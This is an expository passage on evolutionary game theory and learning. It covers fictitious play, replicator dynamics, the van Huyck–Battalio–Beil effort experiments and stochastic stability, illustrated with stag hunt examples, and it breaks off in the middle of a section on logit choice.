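In the stag hunt experiments, people changed their choices over many rounds of play. Theories of learning are meant to explain such changes. In these theories, people play the same game repeatedly, observe something about the results and adjust. The equilibrium a group reaches can then depend on where it started.

### What players observe and do

The simplest learning rule is to play the best response to the other player's last choice. Suppose Rowena hunts stag in the first round and Colin hunts hare. In the second round she switches to hare and he switches to stag, and they keep swapping forever. Each gets 0 and 4 in alternate rounds, an average of 2, which is less than either would get in either equilibrium.

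In fictitious play, a player counts how often the other has chosen each option in all earlier rounds, treats these frequencies as probabilities and plays the best response. After the same bad start, Rowena and Colin swap choices in the second round, so each has seen the other choose Stag once and Hare once. Each puts the chance of Stag at 50 per cent, well below the 80 per cent needed to make Stag the better choice, so both hunt hare from then on.

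A longer memory doesn't always help players coordinate. Suppose two drivers start on mismatched sides, use fictitious play, and repeat their own last choice whenever the other's past choices are evenly split. They then mismatch in every round. Each driver's choices approach half left and half right, as in the mixed equilibrium, but the drivers never pass safely, whereas in that equilibrium they would do so half the time.

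Reinforcement requires much less information. A player keeps a running total of what each option has earned and chooses each option with probability proportional to its total. They don't need to know the payoff table, or even that there is another player. If a hunter starts with 4 points on each option, a successful stag hunt raises the chance of choosing Stag again from 50 to 69 per cent, while an unsuccessful one leaves it at 50 per cent.

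Players can also imitate each other. In a large population, each player occasionally compares payoffs with another chosen at random. If the other is doing better, the first switches to the other's option with a probability proportional to the difference in payoffs.

### The replicator equation

In a large population, this kind of imitation leads on average to the replicator equation,

dx_i/dt = x_i [u_i(x) − ū(x)]

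where x_i is the share of the population using option i, u_i(x) is that option's average payoff, and ū(x) is the average payoff in the whole population. An option spreads if it pays more than average and declines if it pays less. Biologists use the same equation for animals that inherit their behaviour and have more offspring when it pays well.

In the running stag hunt, let x be the share of hunters choosing Stag. Stag pays 5x on average and Hare pays 4, so the equation becomes

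dx/dt = x(1 − x)(5x − 4).

The last factor is negative below the threshold of 4/5 and positive above it. If 70 per cent hunt stag, the average payoff from Stag is 3.5, less than the 4 from Hare, so the share hunting stag falls. If 85 per cent hunt stag, the average payoff from Stag is 4.25, so the share rises. The table shows both populations over time, in arbitrary units.

| Time | Starting at 70% Stag | Starting at 85% Stag |
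|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 85% |
| 1 | 48% | 89% |
| 2 | 5% | 93% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 97% |

Both populations begin with a large majority hunting stag and learn in the same way, but one ends up with everyone hunting hare and the other with everyone hunting stag. The Hare equilibrium's basin of attraction is every share of stag hunters below 80 per cent, and the Stag equilibrium's is every share above it. This fits the earlier experiments that Dal Bó and colleagues pooled, where the share choosing Stag started well below 80 per cent and then declined.

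In the first population, people who switch always move to the option that currently pays more, yet the average payoff falls from 3.65 to 3.2 before recovering to 4. It falls because each hunter who gives up on stag makes the remaining stag hunters less likely to succeed.

The replicator equation doesn't determine where a population starts. To predict the outcome, a theorist has to explain first choices some other way, such as by a focal point or a habit from a similar game.

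### What stability implies

In his 2002 article, Samuelson summarised the link between learning and equilibrium by saying that stable outcomes are Nash equilibria. An outcome is stable if the population returns to it after any small disturbance. An outcome that is not a Nash equilibrium cannot be stable. If everyone uses an option that isn't a best response to itself, a few people who try a better one will earn more, others will follow, and the population will move away. Strict equilibria are stable under the replicator equation, but the stag hunt's mixed equilibrium is not.

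This result applies only to places where a population can settle. It doesn't guarantee that the population will settle anywhere.

A population can settle into a stable pattern and still coordinate badly. In *An "Evolutionary" Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil's Experimental Results*, Crawford (1991) describes drivers who meet at a crossroads and choose Go or Stop. Each gets 1 if they choose differently and 0 if they choose the same. When nothing distinguishes one driver from the other, the only stable outcome is for half the population to go and half to stop, so half of all meetings go wrong. A traffic light lets drivers base their choice on the colour they see. There are then two stable outcomes: either everyone goes on green and stops on red, or everyone does the reverse. Every meeting succeeds in both.

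### Dominated strategies that survive

Refinements of Nash equilibrium eliminate equilibria in which someone uses a weakly dominated strategy. In *Learning to Be Imperfect* (1995), Ken Binmore, John Gale and Larry Samuelson showed that learning can fail to eliminate them. They studied the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide some money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing.

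In their simplified version, a proposer divides 4 units by making a high or a low offer. A high offer gives each player 2, and the responder always accepts it. A low offer gives the proposer 3 and the responder 1 if the responder accepts, and gives both 0 otherwise. Refusing low offers is a weakly dominated strategy, because it leaves the responder with 1 less than accepting would when the offer is low and makes no difference when it is high. A proposer who reasons backwards from the responder's choice therefore makes a low offer, and the responder accepts it.

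Let p be the share of proposers who make low offers and q the share of responders who would refuse them. A low offer earns 3(1 − q) on average, compared with 2 from a high one, so low offers become rarer whenever q is above 1/3. Refusing costs a responder p on average. Under the replicator equation, with one population of proposers and one of responders,

dp/dt = p(1 − p)(1 − 3q) and dq/dt = −p q(1 − q).

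The share of responders who would refuse a low offer always falls, but it falls more slowly as low offers become rare, because being willing to refuse then costs almost nothing. Suppose that at first 20 per cent of proposers make low offers and 60 per cent of responders would refuse them. Low offers die out while about 52 per cent of responders would still refuse, and everyone splits the money equally. If half the proposers make low offers at first instead, refusal stays costly long enough for the share who would refuse to fall below one third, and low offers then take over.

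The fair outcome can break down, because once nobody makes low offers, nothing stops the share of responders who would refuse them from drifting downwards. If that share falls below one third, low offers become profitable again. Binmore, Gale and Samuelson added a small amount of random behaviour and found that fair offers can persist if responders behave more randomly than proposers. This is plausible, because a responder who rarely sees a low offer has little reason to learn how to answer one. Many people refuse low offers in experiments, and a sense of fairness may be the main reason, but in the model refusal could survive without it.

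### Learning that never settles

Lloyd Shapley found in 1964 that fictitious play can cycle forever. In one version of his game, Rowena and Colin each choose one of three cafés arranged in a circle. Rowena gets 1 if she chooses the same café as Colin, and Colin gets 1 if he chooses the next one clockwise from hers. All other payoffs are 0. In the only equilibrium, both players choose each café with probability 1/3.

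Suppose both start at the first café. Colin moves to the second because Rowena has always been at the first. Once he has been at the second more often than anywhere else, she follows him there. When she has been at the second more often than at the first, he moves to the third, and so on round the circle.

Each player's new choice has to outweigh a longer record before the other player responds, so each stage lasts longer than the one before. If players stay put when a record is tied, the stages last 1, 2, 4, 7, 12, 19 and 29 rounds. The players' records never settle at one third for each café. But the players earn more in total than in equilibrium, because one or the other earns 1 in every round, while their equilibrium payoffs add up to only 2/3 on average.

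A very broad class of learning rules shares fictitious play's failure to reach equilibrium in some games. Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, call a learning process uncoupled if each player's adjustment depends on everyone's actions and that player's own payoffs, but not on the other players' payoffs. This seems a natural requirement, since people can see what others do more easily than why they do it. The paper proves that no uncoupled process that responds smoothly to the current state of play converges to equilibrium in every game, even among games with only one equilibrium.

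One of their examples has three players in a circle, each choosing between two options and trying to differ from the next player. In the only equilibrium, all three choose each option half the time. The proof goes as follows:

1. Suppose that player 1 now chooses one option 51 per cent of the time, while the other two players stay at 50 per cent.
2. If one of player 3's payoffs were about 1.04 instead of 1, this would be the equilibrium. A process that converges in that game must leave player 1 at 51 per cent.
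3. Player 1's adjustment can't depend on player 3's payoffs, so player 1 must also stay at 51 per cent in the original game.
4. The same argument applies to the other players. If nobody corrects their own departure from equilibrium, some small disturbances grow instead of dying out.

Despite this theorem, uncoupled processes do converge in some families of games, including one that contains coordination games such as the stag hunt and the driving game. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) also gives a rule that always reaches a pure equilibrium if the game has one. If nobody changed their choice between the last two rounds and yours was a best response, you repeat it. Otherwise, you choose at random.

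Under this rule, the hunters in the stag hunt are guaranteed to settle on an equilibrium. They take ten rounds on average to play the same one twice in a row, after which they stay there. They are equally likely to end up with Stag or Hare, because the search does not depend on how high each equilibrium's payoffs are. The rule can be extremely slow when there are many options. Two people trying to choose the same place out of 100 would need about a million rounds.

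### When each player tries to predict the other

Rational players might do better than the crude rules described so far. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that such players can learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give some probability, however small, to the strategies the others are actually using. But Foster and Young showed in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) that this can be impossible when players don't know each other's payoffs.

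In one version of matching pennies, player A wants the coins to match and player B wants them to differ. Each combination of heads and tails also brings a different prize, such as an ice cream or a bag of chips, and neither player knows how much the other values the prizes. If A predicts that B will probably play tails, A plays tails too. But if B is equally good at predicting, B expects this and plays heads, which makes A's prediction wrong.

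Both predictions can be accurate only if the players randomise. But a rational player randomises only when the two options have exactly the same expected payoff. If B thinks there is a 12.7 per cent chance that A will play heads, B's valuations of four different prizes would have to make B's two options equally good at exactly that figure. When valuations can take any value in a range, the probability of this is zero. Foster and Young extended the argument to players who care about future rounds and to every learning rule that uses only observed choices. In games of this kind, at least one player never learns to predict the other, and play doesn't come close to equilibrium.

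This result depends on the players' interests conflicting. In matching pennies, a player who correctly predicts the other's move and acts on it gives the other a reason to switch. In the stag hunt, a hunter who predicts Stag and acts on it gives the other a reason to choose Stag too. Because accurate predictions reinforce each other in this way, prediction is much less of a problem in coordination games.

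### Using an accidental match

Focal points work only if players describe their options in the same way. In *Learning How to Cooperate* (1990), Vincent Crawford and Hans Haller asked what two players could do if they played repeatedly but had no shared labels for their options. For example, each might see the same options in a different order and under different names. The players can still recognise the options they have used, so they can use the history of play to tell options apart.

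With two options, two players choose at random until they happen to match, which takes two rounds on average. They then both repeat the option that produced the match, which serves as a precedent because both players saw it.

Unsuccessful rounds can also help. If there are three options and the two players choose different ones, both can choose the remaining option next and match for certain. With 100 options, they have only a 1 per cent chance of matching at first. But after one failure, they can choose randomly between the two options already tried. They then match after about three rounds on average, compared with 100 for players who keep choosing randomly from all the options.

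Repeating what worked keeps players coordinated because they know that they want the same thing and interpret the history in the same way. Two players who have matched could do just as well with another rule, such as agreeing to switch options together every round.

### The minimum-effort game

Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil ran the best-known experiments on whether groups can learn their way to a good equilibrium. In *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990), van Huyck, Battalio and Beil had groups of 14 to 16 students choose an effort from 1 to 7. Each student's payoff in dollars was

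0.2 × (lowest effort in the group) − 0.1 × (own effort) + 0.6.

The table shows the payoffs for three of the seven efforts.

| Own effort | Lowest is 7 | Lowest is 4 | Lowest is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.30 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | – | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 1 | – | – | 0.70 |

If everyone chooses the same effort level, anyone who changes alone earns less, so there are seven strict equilibria. Each person earns $1.30 if everyone chooses 7 and $0.70 if everyone chooses 1. The students knew the payoffs, couldn't communicate, and learned the lowest effort after each round.

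In the first round, 31 per cent of players chose an effort of 7 and only 2 per cent chose 1. By the tenth round, 72 per cent were choosing 1, and it was the most common choice in every group.

The students seem to have understood the game. When van Huyck and colleagues removed the cost of effort, so that 7 could never pay less than a lower choice, 84 per cent chose 7 immediately and 96 per cent had reached it by the fifth round. The researchers then restored the cost, and within five rounds 84 per cent were choosing 1, even though the groups had just coordinated on the best outcome.

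The incentives help to explain this. Raising effort by one level costs 10 cents and brings in 20 cents only if everyone else chooses at least that level, so it is worthwhile only if the chance that they all do is above one half. In a group of 15 whose members choose independently, each of the other 14 must be at least 95 per cent likely to choose that level or higher, compared with just over 50 per cent for a single partner.

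Some of the same students later played in pairs with the same payoffs. When they had a new partner each round, 37 per cent chose 7 at first, and effort levels showed no clear trend. When they kept the same partner, 90 per cent reached 7 within seven rounds. Crawford suggests that people in fixed pairs were also trying to influence what their partner would do later. Someone who chooses 7 after a bad round loses money immediately but may persuade the partner to choose 7 too.

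Later experiments confirm that group size affects coordination. For example, Di Girolamo (2015) found that groups of three coordinated better than groups of six in a ten-round version of the game.

### The median-effort game

In *Strategic Uncertainty, Equilibrium Selection, and Coordination Failure in Average Opinion Games* (1991), van Huyck, Battalio and Beil replaced the lowest effort with the median, the middle effort when all nine members of a group are ranked. In the main version, the payoff in dollars was

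0.1 × median − 0.05 × (median − own effort)² + 0.6.

If everyone chooses 7, each player again earns $1.30, and if everyone chooses 1, each earns $0.70. But one cautious player can no longer lower the others' payoffs, because the median stays at 7 when all the others choose 7.

The groups converged on whatever their median had been in the first round. This happened in all 12 trials across the main version and two variants, though the first median differed between groups. In the main version, all six groups ended up in an equilibrium below the best one. Members of a group that started at 4 stayed there and earned $1.00 each, although they could all see that 7 would pay 30 cents more.

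The first median seems to have become a precedent, but Omar Al-Ubaydli points out in a discussion of group stag hunts that a group may instead repeat an outcome because its members have lasting traits, such as an aversion to risk. Those traits would then have produced both the first outcome and the later ones. To separate these explanations, an experimenter would have to change a group's early history without changing its members.

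### Testing Harsanyi and Selten's predictions

Harsanyi and Selten's theory should predict behaviour from the first round. Crawford calculated what share of people's first choices the theory predicted correctly, with and without its priority for payoff dominance. Random guessing among seven effort levels would be right 14 per cent of the time.

| Game | Prediction with priority | Correct | Prediction without priority | Correct |
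|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum, large group | 7 | 31% | 1 | 2% |
| Minimum, random pairs | 7 | 37% | 4 | 17% |
| Median, main version | 7 | 15% | 7 | 15% |
| Median, no payoff for missing the median | 7 | 52% | 7 | 52% |
| Median, no bonus for a higher median | 4 | 41% | 4 | 41% |

Most of these figures are better than chance, which is impressive for a theory that uses no data about behaviour. But they fall far short of the theory's requirement that all players reach the same conclusion. In the large-group minimum game, the predictions of the version without payoff dominance were almost always wrong for the first round and mostly right for the last. The players reached the predicted outcome by watching each other rather than by working it out beforehand.

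### Why early differences have lasting effects

Crawford shows that adjustment towards the lowest effort isn't enough to explain why the large groups fell to 1. Suppose that three players choose 6, 5 and 4, and each then moves a quarter of the way towards the lowest effort. Their new efforts are 5.5, 4.75 and 4, so the minimum is still 4. However long they continue, the other two approach 4 and nobody goes below it. But in the experiment, the minimum fell in 9 of the 13 cases in which it could have.

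Crawford's explanation is that people respond differently to the same news. In a simplified form of his model, player i's effort in each round after the first is

x_i,t = (1 − β) x_i,t−1 + β y_t−1 + ζ_i,t

where y_t−1 is the lowest or median effort in the previous round and β is how far players adjust towards it. The last term, ζ_i,t, is a random difference in how player i interprets what has happened. These differences average zero and shrink as people learn to predict one another. If they shrink quickly enough, the group settles on an equilibrium.

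The model includes simpler learning rules as special cases. If β is 1 and there are no random differences, everyone plays the best response to the last round. If β shrinks as more rounds are played, the rule is a form of fictitious play. For the large-group minimum game, Crawford estimated β at 0.25, so people moved only about a quarter of the way towards the latest minimum.

Random differences in how players react can push the group's effort down even if they average zero. In a large group, at least one person is likely to choose less than the previous minimum, which sets a new minimum. The others then move towards it, and the process repeats. Someone who chooses unusually high effort does not pull the group up in the same way. When payoffs depend on the median instead, choices that are too high and too low roughly cancel out.

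Averaged over many possible histories, the effort that a group finally reaches is approximately

α + βμS

where α is the average starting effort and S adds up, over all rounds, how much the players differ. The number μ is the value one would expect for the minimum or median of a group of standard normal random numbers, which have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. It is zero for the median and −1.74 for the minimum of 15.

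For the large-group minimum game, Crawford estimated α at 5.45 and thought S was very unlikely to be below 10. If S is at least 10, the predicted final effort is at most 5.45 − 0.25 × 1.74 × 10 = 1.10. With the other numbers unchanged, this limit would be about 2.3 for groups of six and 3.3 for groups of three, which is consistent with the finding that smaller groups do better. For the main median game, μ is zero, so the prediction is the starting average of 4.75.

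Random pairs also have no drift, even though the lower effort in each pair determines the payoffs. With these payoffs, a player's best response is the median effort of the whole population, because half of the potential partners choose at least that much. In the model, the random pairs are therefore playing a kind of median game, and their predicted final effort is close to their starting average of 4.30.

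Crawford also considered reinforcement, which adjusts about ten times too slowly to match these results. Players who know the payoff table can see which effort would have been best, even if they didn't choose it. Alvin Roth found that reinforcement fitted the minimum game much better when players reacted as if they had made the most successful choice in the group.

Crawford had to estimate the model's parameters separately for each game from the same experiments he wanted to explain, so the close fit is weaker evidence than a successful forecast would be. But the direction of the drift depends on whether the minimum or the median determines payoffs, not on those estimates, and in the minimum game the drift is stronger in larger groups. Crawford and Bruno Broseta later extended the model to groups that first bid for the right to play the median game, where the drift was upwards.

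The model also suggests that the first round is less decisive than it appeared in the median experiments. In simulations with Crawford's estimates, the first median accounts for 46 per cent of the variation in final medians in the main version, and 58 and 81 per cent in the two variants. Much of the rest comes from the next few rounds, when players still differ in how they respond. In a much larger sample of groups, some would probably have settled away from their first median.

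## Rare mistakes and the very long run

Learning can lead a population to either equilibrium of the stag hunt, and both equilibria survive a small disturbance. In 1990, Dean Foster and Peyton Young argued that this test of stability is too weak. Mailath (1997) explains in *Do People Play Nash Equilibrium?* that the test considers only a single disturbance, whereas real populations face small ones continually. Eventually, enough of them will coincide to push the population into the other equilibrium's basin of attraction.

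Foster and Young modelled shocks to the population as a whole. *Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Kandori, Mailath and Rob, 1993) instead assumes that each person occasionally mutates, which means choosing a strategy without regard to payoffs. They might be experimenting, new to the group or mistaken. These mutations would average out in an infinite population, so the model needs a finite one.

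### A hundred hunters

Sandholm (1998), in *History Independent Prediction in Evolutionary Game Theory*, describes a simple version of the model. With 100 hunters, it works like this:

1. All the hunters begin a period with the same choice, Stag or Hare.
2. Each hunter independently switches to the other option with a small probability ε, the mutation rate.
3. Everyone then switches to the best response to the new mix of choices, so the hunters all agree again by the end of the period.

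Stag is the best response only if more than 80 per cent of the population hunts stag. If everyone starts with Stag, 20 mutations leave the two options equally good, and 21 make everyone switch to Hare. If everyone starts with Hare, it takes 81 mutations to make everyone switch to Stag. The probability that at least k of the 100 hunters mutate in the same period is

Σ C(100, z) ε^z (1 − ε)^(100 − z), summed over z from k to 100,

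where C(100, z) is the number of ways to choose z hunters from 100.

| Mutation rate | Probability of leaving all-Stag | Probability of leaving all-Hare | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8 × 10⁻⁴ | 2 × 10⁻⁶² | 4 × 10⁵⁸ |
| 1% | 1 × 10⁻²¹ | 1 × 10⁻¹⁴² | 9 × 10¹²⁰ |
| 0.1% | 2 × 10⁻⁴² | 1 × 10⁻²²³ | 1 × 10¹⁸¹ |

Both switches are very unlikely when the mutation rate ε is low, but the switch to Stag needs 60 more mutations than the switch to Hare. Each extra mutation multiplies the probability by roughly ε, so the ratio of the probability of switching to Hare to that of switching to Stag grows without limit as ε falls.

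These probabilities determine how the hunters divide their time. Over a very long period, they must switch from Stag to Hare about as often as from Hare to Stag, so

(share of time at Stag) × (probability of leaving Stag) = (share of time at Hare) × (probability of leaving Hare).

With a mutation rate of 1 per cent, the population therefore spends about 10¹²¹ periods at Hare for each one at Stag, wherever it started. An equilibrium is stochastically stable if its share of time stays positive as the mutation rate falls to zero. In this game, only Hare is stochastically stable.

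The effect of the mutation rate is easier to see when the two equilibria are more evenly matched. Suppose there are only ten hunters and a hare is worth 3, so that leaving Stag takes five mutations and leaving Hare takes seven. The hunters then spend about one period in 39 at Stag if the mutation rate is 20 per cent, one in 180 if it is 10 per cent, and one in 21,000 if it is 1 per cent. They never stop switching between the two equilibria, but they spend a smaller share of the time at Stag as the mutation rate falls.

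### Risk dominance again

In a population of 100 where a hare is worth h, leaving Hare takes about 20h mutations and leaving Stag takes about 100 − 20h. Stag is therefore stochastically stable when h is below 2.5, and Hare is when h is above 2.5. Risk dominance gives the same boundary. Mailath and colleagues proved that in symmetric two-by-two games with two strict equilibria, the population spends nearly all its time at the risk-dominant one.

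Global games give the same answer, but they rely on players' private doubts about the payoffs. Here, the hunters know the payoffs and simply respond to what others are doing. In a game this small, any learning rule that moves people towards the better-paying option produces the same two basins of attraction.

The two approaches disagree when more than two hunters must cooperate. Suppose three people are drawn at random from a large population for each hunt, and they catch a stag only if all three take part. If a share q of the population hunts stag, a stag hunter gets 5q² on average. Stag has the larger basin if it is the best response at q = 1/2, which requires a hare to be worth less than 1.25. The boundary in the global game was 1.67. With groups of ten, the boundaries fall to about 0.01 and 0.5, so rare mutations favor large-scale cooperation over a much narrower range of hare values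 than private doubts do.

Mailath makes a similar calculation for teams of workers whose output depends on the lowest effort, and considers it an attractive way to model why cooperation can be harder in large groups. Larger groups also cooperated less in the minimum-effort experiments, but those experiments lasted only a few rounds, so they are not evidence that mutations caused the effect.

### Learning from a sample of the past

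*The Evolution of Conventions* (Young, 1993) reached similar results with players who know even less. Over many rounds, different people drawn from a large population play the game. Each looks at a random sample of what others did in recent rounds and chooses the best response to it, but occasionally makes a mistake.

If nobody makes mistakes, the players in many games eventually settle on a convention, an equilibrium that people follow because they expect others to follow it. *Coalitional stochastic stability* (2008) describes a convention as a state in which everyone has played their part in the same equilibrium for as long as anybody can remember. For players to settle on one, the sample of past play that each of them looks at must be small enough compared with the remembered record. Otherwise, they may keep responding to the same past mismatches.

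Suppose two new hunters play the stag hunt in each round, and each looks at ten of the last 30 rounds to see what people in the other hunter's position did. If everyone has been hunting stag, three mistakes on one side can be enough to end the convention. A hunter whose sample contains all three expects only 3.5 from Stag and chooses Hare, which pays 4. If several hunters in a row draw such samples, the other side will start to see hare hunting and may switch too. Leaving the Hare convention takes nine mistakes, because a hunter expects more than 4 from Stag only if at least nine of the ten sampled hunters chose it.

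Hare is therefore stochastically stable in this model as well. But the mistakes don't have to happen all at once, as long as hunters still remember them. The number needed to overturn a convention depends on the size of the sample rather than the population, so hunters who look at only a few earlier rounds can overturn one much more easily than 100 hunters who see what everyone is doing.

### Three equilibria

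With only two equilibria, we can find the stochastically stable one by comparing two numbers. With three or more, the population may move from one equilibrium to another by way of a third, so we also have to consider indirect routes. The method, which uses mathematical results by Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell, goes as follows:

1. For each pair of equilibria, find the smallest number of mutations that can take the population directly from one to the other. This is the cost of that transition.
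2. Choose one equilibrium as the destination. Draw one arrow out of each of the others, so that following the arrows from anywhere leads to the destination. This set of arrows is called a tree.
3. Add up the costs of the arrows, and find the cheapest tree for that destination.
4. Repeat this for every equilibrium. The one with the cheapest tree is stochastically stable.

The method works because an equilibrium's share of time is proportional to a sum over all the trees that lead to it. Each tree contributes the product of the probabilities of its transitions, which is roughly ε raised to the power of the total number of mistakes those transitions require. When ε is small, the tree that requires the fewest mistakes contributes far more than all the others combined.

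For example, we can add a third option, Boar, to the stag hunt. Two boar hunters get 6 each. A boar hunter whose partner chooses Hare gets 2.5, and one whose partner chooses Stag gets nothing. The table shows the payoff to the player choosing the row.

| | Against Stag | Against Hare | Against Boar |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Hare** | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| **Boar** | 0 | 2.5 | 6 |

All three matched outcomes are strict equilibria, and Boar has the highest payoff of the three. Boar also risk-dominates each of the others in a pairwise comparison. If the partner is equally likely to choose Boar or Hare, Boar yields 4.25 on average and Hare yields 4. If the partner is equally likely to choose Boar or Stag, Boar yields 3 on average and Stag yields 2.5.

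The costs of moving between equilibria in a population of 100 are:

| From | To Stag | To Hare | To Boar |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | – | 21 | 67 |
| **Hare** | 81 | – | 43 |
| **Boar** | 81 | 34 | – |

Surprisingly, moving the population from Boar to Hare takes the fewest mutants when they choose Stag. Boar yields nothing against Stag, so 34 mutants are enough to make Hare the best response, compared with 58 if they all choose Hare. With 34 mutants choosing Stag, the other hunters expect 0.66 × 6 = 3.96 from Boar and 4 from Hare, so everyone switches to Hare, including the mutants.

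The lowest-resistance tree leading to Hare has one arrow from Stag and one from Boar, with a total resistance of 21 + 34 = 55. For Boar, the lowest-resistance tree goes from Stag to Hare to Boar, with a total of 21 + 43 = 64. For Stag, it goes from Boar to Hare to Stag, with a total of 34 + 81 = 115. Hare is therefore stochastically stable, although it has a lower payoff than both other equilibria and loses the pairwise comparison with Boar.

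Without the Stag option, leaving Boar would take 58 mutations and leaving Hare 43, so Boar would be stochastically stable. Stag changes the outcome even though the population almost never settles on it. The same would hold if a shared stag were worth only 3, making Stag a dominated strategy. In experiments by Ross and colleagues, dominated strategies could also change which equilibrium people reached, though those players seem to have expected others to use them deliberately.

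In some larger games, we can find the selected strategy without drawing trees. Sandholm reports a result by Glenn Ellison that a strategy is selected if it is a best response whenever at least half of a player's opponents use it, whatever the rest do. Boar fails this test because its payoff is only 3 when half the population hunts boar and the other half hunts stag. Hare also fails, because Boar is better when half hunt hare and half hunt boar.

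Ellison also found a test that works in this example. It compares the fewest mutations needed to leave an equilibrium with the fewest needed to reach it from the most distant alternative. Leaving Hare takes at least 43 mutations, while reaching it takes no more than 34 from either of the other equilibria, so Hare must be stochastically stable. Sandholm (2007) notes in *Evolutionary Game Theory* that this test is often much simpler than the tree method but doesn't always give a complete answer.

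### When one mutation is enough

All the equilibria so far have been strict, so a single mutation is never enough to upset them in a large population. Samuelson, working alone and with Georg Nöldeke, studied games whose equilibria are not strict. In the joint-venture game, for example, both partners get 2 if both choose In and nothing otherwise. If everyone chooses Out and one person switches to In, the others have some chance of meeting a willing partner, so In becomes their best response. One mutation is therefore enough to leave the all-Out equilibrium, whereas practically everyone would have to mutate to leave the all-In equilibrium. Mutations thus remove the equilibrium in weakly dominated strategies, as the refinements did.

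Other games have a set of connected equilibria that the population can move through one mutation at a time. In the ultimatum game, for example, responders who never see a low offer lose nothing by becoming willing to accept one. Mailath explains that stochastic stability then often selects a set of equilibria rather than a single one. The equilibria in such a set may differ only in how people would respond to something that never happens.

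### Why the starting point can still matter

The conclusion that the starting point doesn't matter applies to the very long run. In the learning models and the median-effort experiments, which covered shorter periods, groups often stayed close to where they began, so both findings can be true.

Suppose that all 100 hunters start with Stag, and let P be the probability that they leave it in a given period. The probability that they have left at least once after t periods is

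1 − (1 − P)^t.

With a mutation rate of 1 per cent, P is about 10⁻²¹. After a million periods, the chance that the hunters have ever left Stag is about one in 10¹⁵, so anyone who knows where they started can predict their behaviour almost perfectly. But if P stays the same and t grows without limit, the chance that they have left approaches 1. They will occasionally return to Stag, but only after vastly longer spells at Hare.

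Stochastic stability analysis takes time to infinity first, then the mutation rate to zero. According to Mailath, this order is why history doesn't affect the result. If we instead fix the number of periods and let the mutation rate fall to zero, P falls too, and the hunters almost certainly stay at the equilibrium they reached first.

A larger population has a similar effect, because more people have to mutate at the same time. Sandholm describes a general theorem about populations in which people revise their choices gradually. Over any fixed length of time, a large enough population will almost certainly stay very close to the path given by a deterministic equation. If people imitate each other in the way described earlier, that equation is the replicator equation, and where the population ends up depends on where it starts.

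### Four time horizons

*Muddling Through* (Binmore and Samuelson, 1994) distinguishes four time horizons. The table applies them to a population in which 85 per cent hunt stag at first.

| Horizon | What happens in general | What these hunters do |
|---|---|---|
| Short run | The population has little chance to move from its starting point | About 85% hunt stag |
| Medium run | People begin to respond to payoffs | More of them take up Stag |
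| Long run | The population may reach an equilibrium, which depends on the starting point | Everyone hunts stag |
| Ultralong run | Random shocks repeatedly move the population from one equilibrium to another | Almost everyone hunts hare nearly all the time |

The terms can be confusing because Mailath and colleagues use "long-run equilibrium" for the outcome that Binmore and Samuelson assign to the ultralong run. By Binmore and Samuelson's definitions, the median-effort groups that settled near their first median had reached the long run within a laboratory session. The groups' dependence on history is therefore compatible with stochastic stability but is not evidence for it.

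In a 1995 paper with Richard Vaughan, Binmore and Samuelson argued that much of the work in building an evolutionary model lies in choosing the order in which to take limits. They studied a finite population whose members learn by imitation and sometimes make mistakes. If the periods between revisions become very short and the population then becomes very large, the replicator equation approximates long-run behavior well. The equation leaves out the random shocks that could move the population to another equilibrium. Leaving them out does little harm in the long run, when such shocks are very unlikely, but they are what matters in the ultralong run. To study the ultralong run, the theorist has to let time go to infinity before population size does.

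Even after that, the order of the remaining limits can matter. In the crossroads game, one driver needs to go and the other to stop. If drivers choose mainly by imitating each other, everyone in a finite population may by chance end up choosing Go. Each driver would then do better by stopping, but no one is left to imitate who stops, so they all keep choosing Go until someone mutates.

If the mutation rate falls to zero while the population stays the same size, the drivers spend nearly all their time either all going or all stopping, and neither state is an equilibrium. If the population grows without limit before the mutation rate falls, an option almost never dies out by accident, and about half the drivers go while the other half stop. Binmore and Samuelson consider the second order of limits more useful, though they see no obvious principle for choosing between the two. They found that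 both orders select the same equilibrium in symmetric two-by-two games with two strict equilibria, such as the stag hunt.

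## How the kind of mistake and the pattern of contact change the result

The hundred hunters spend almost all their time at Hare because leaving Stag takes 21 mutations and leaving Hare takes 81. This comparison settles the result only if hunters mutate equally often at both equilibria. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, pointed out that mutation rates might differ. Theorists often interpret mutations as experiments, and people have less reason to experiment when they already earn the game's highest payoff than when they can see a better outcome.

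Suppose hunters mutate with probability ε when everyone hunts hare, but only ε⁴ when everyone hunts stag. The probability of leaving Hare is then roughly proportional to ε⁸¹, and the probability of leaving Stag to ε⁸⁴, so Stag becomes stochastically stable. If ε is 10 per cent, hunters at Stag mutate one time in 10,000, and the population spends about 90 per cent of its time there. If ε is 1 per cent, it spends about 54,000 periods at Stag for every period at Hare.

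Any exponent above 81/21, or about 3.9, reverses the result in this game. In Bergin and Lipman's example, where a player needs to be only 60 per cent sure that the other will choose the better option before choosing it too, an exponent above 1.5 is enough to reverse the result in a large population.

This works only if the two mutation rates fall at different speeds. Suppose instead that hunters at Stag always mutate a thousand times less often than hunters at Hare. With rates of 10 per cent at Hare and 0.01 per cent at Stag, the population again spends 90 per cent of its time at Stag. But with rates of 1 per cent and 0.001 per cent, the probability of leaving Stag is about 10⁻⁸⁴ and that of leaving Hare about 10⁻¹⁴², so the population spends almost all its time at Hare. Mutation rates in a real population don't shrink towards zero, so their actual values may matter more than which equilibrium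 is stochastically stable.

Bergin and Lipman proved a general version of this. Whatever the learning process and however mutations enter it, a theorist can choose small mutation rates that make the population spend nearly all its time at any strict equilibrium, or divide its time between several in any proportion. They argued that theorists need a model of why people make mistakes before they can predict which equilibria the mistakes will lead to, not that every choice of rates is equally reasonable.

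### Mistakes that depend on their cost

One such model is logit choice, in which people make expensive mistakes less often than cheap ones. If Stag pays d more than Hare on average, a hunter chooses Stag with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−d/η))

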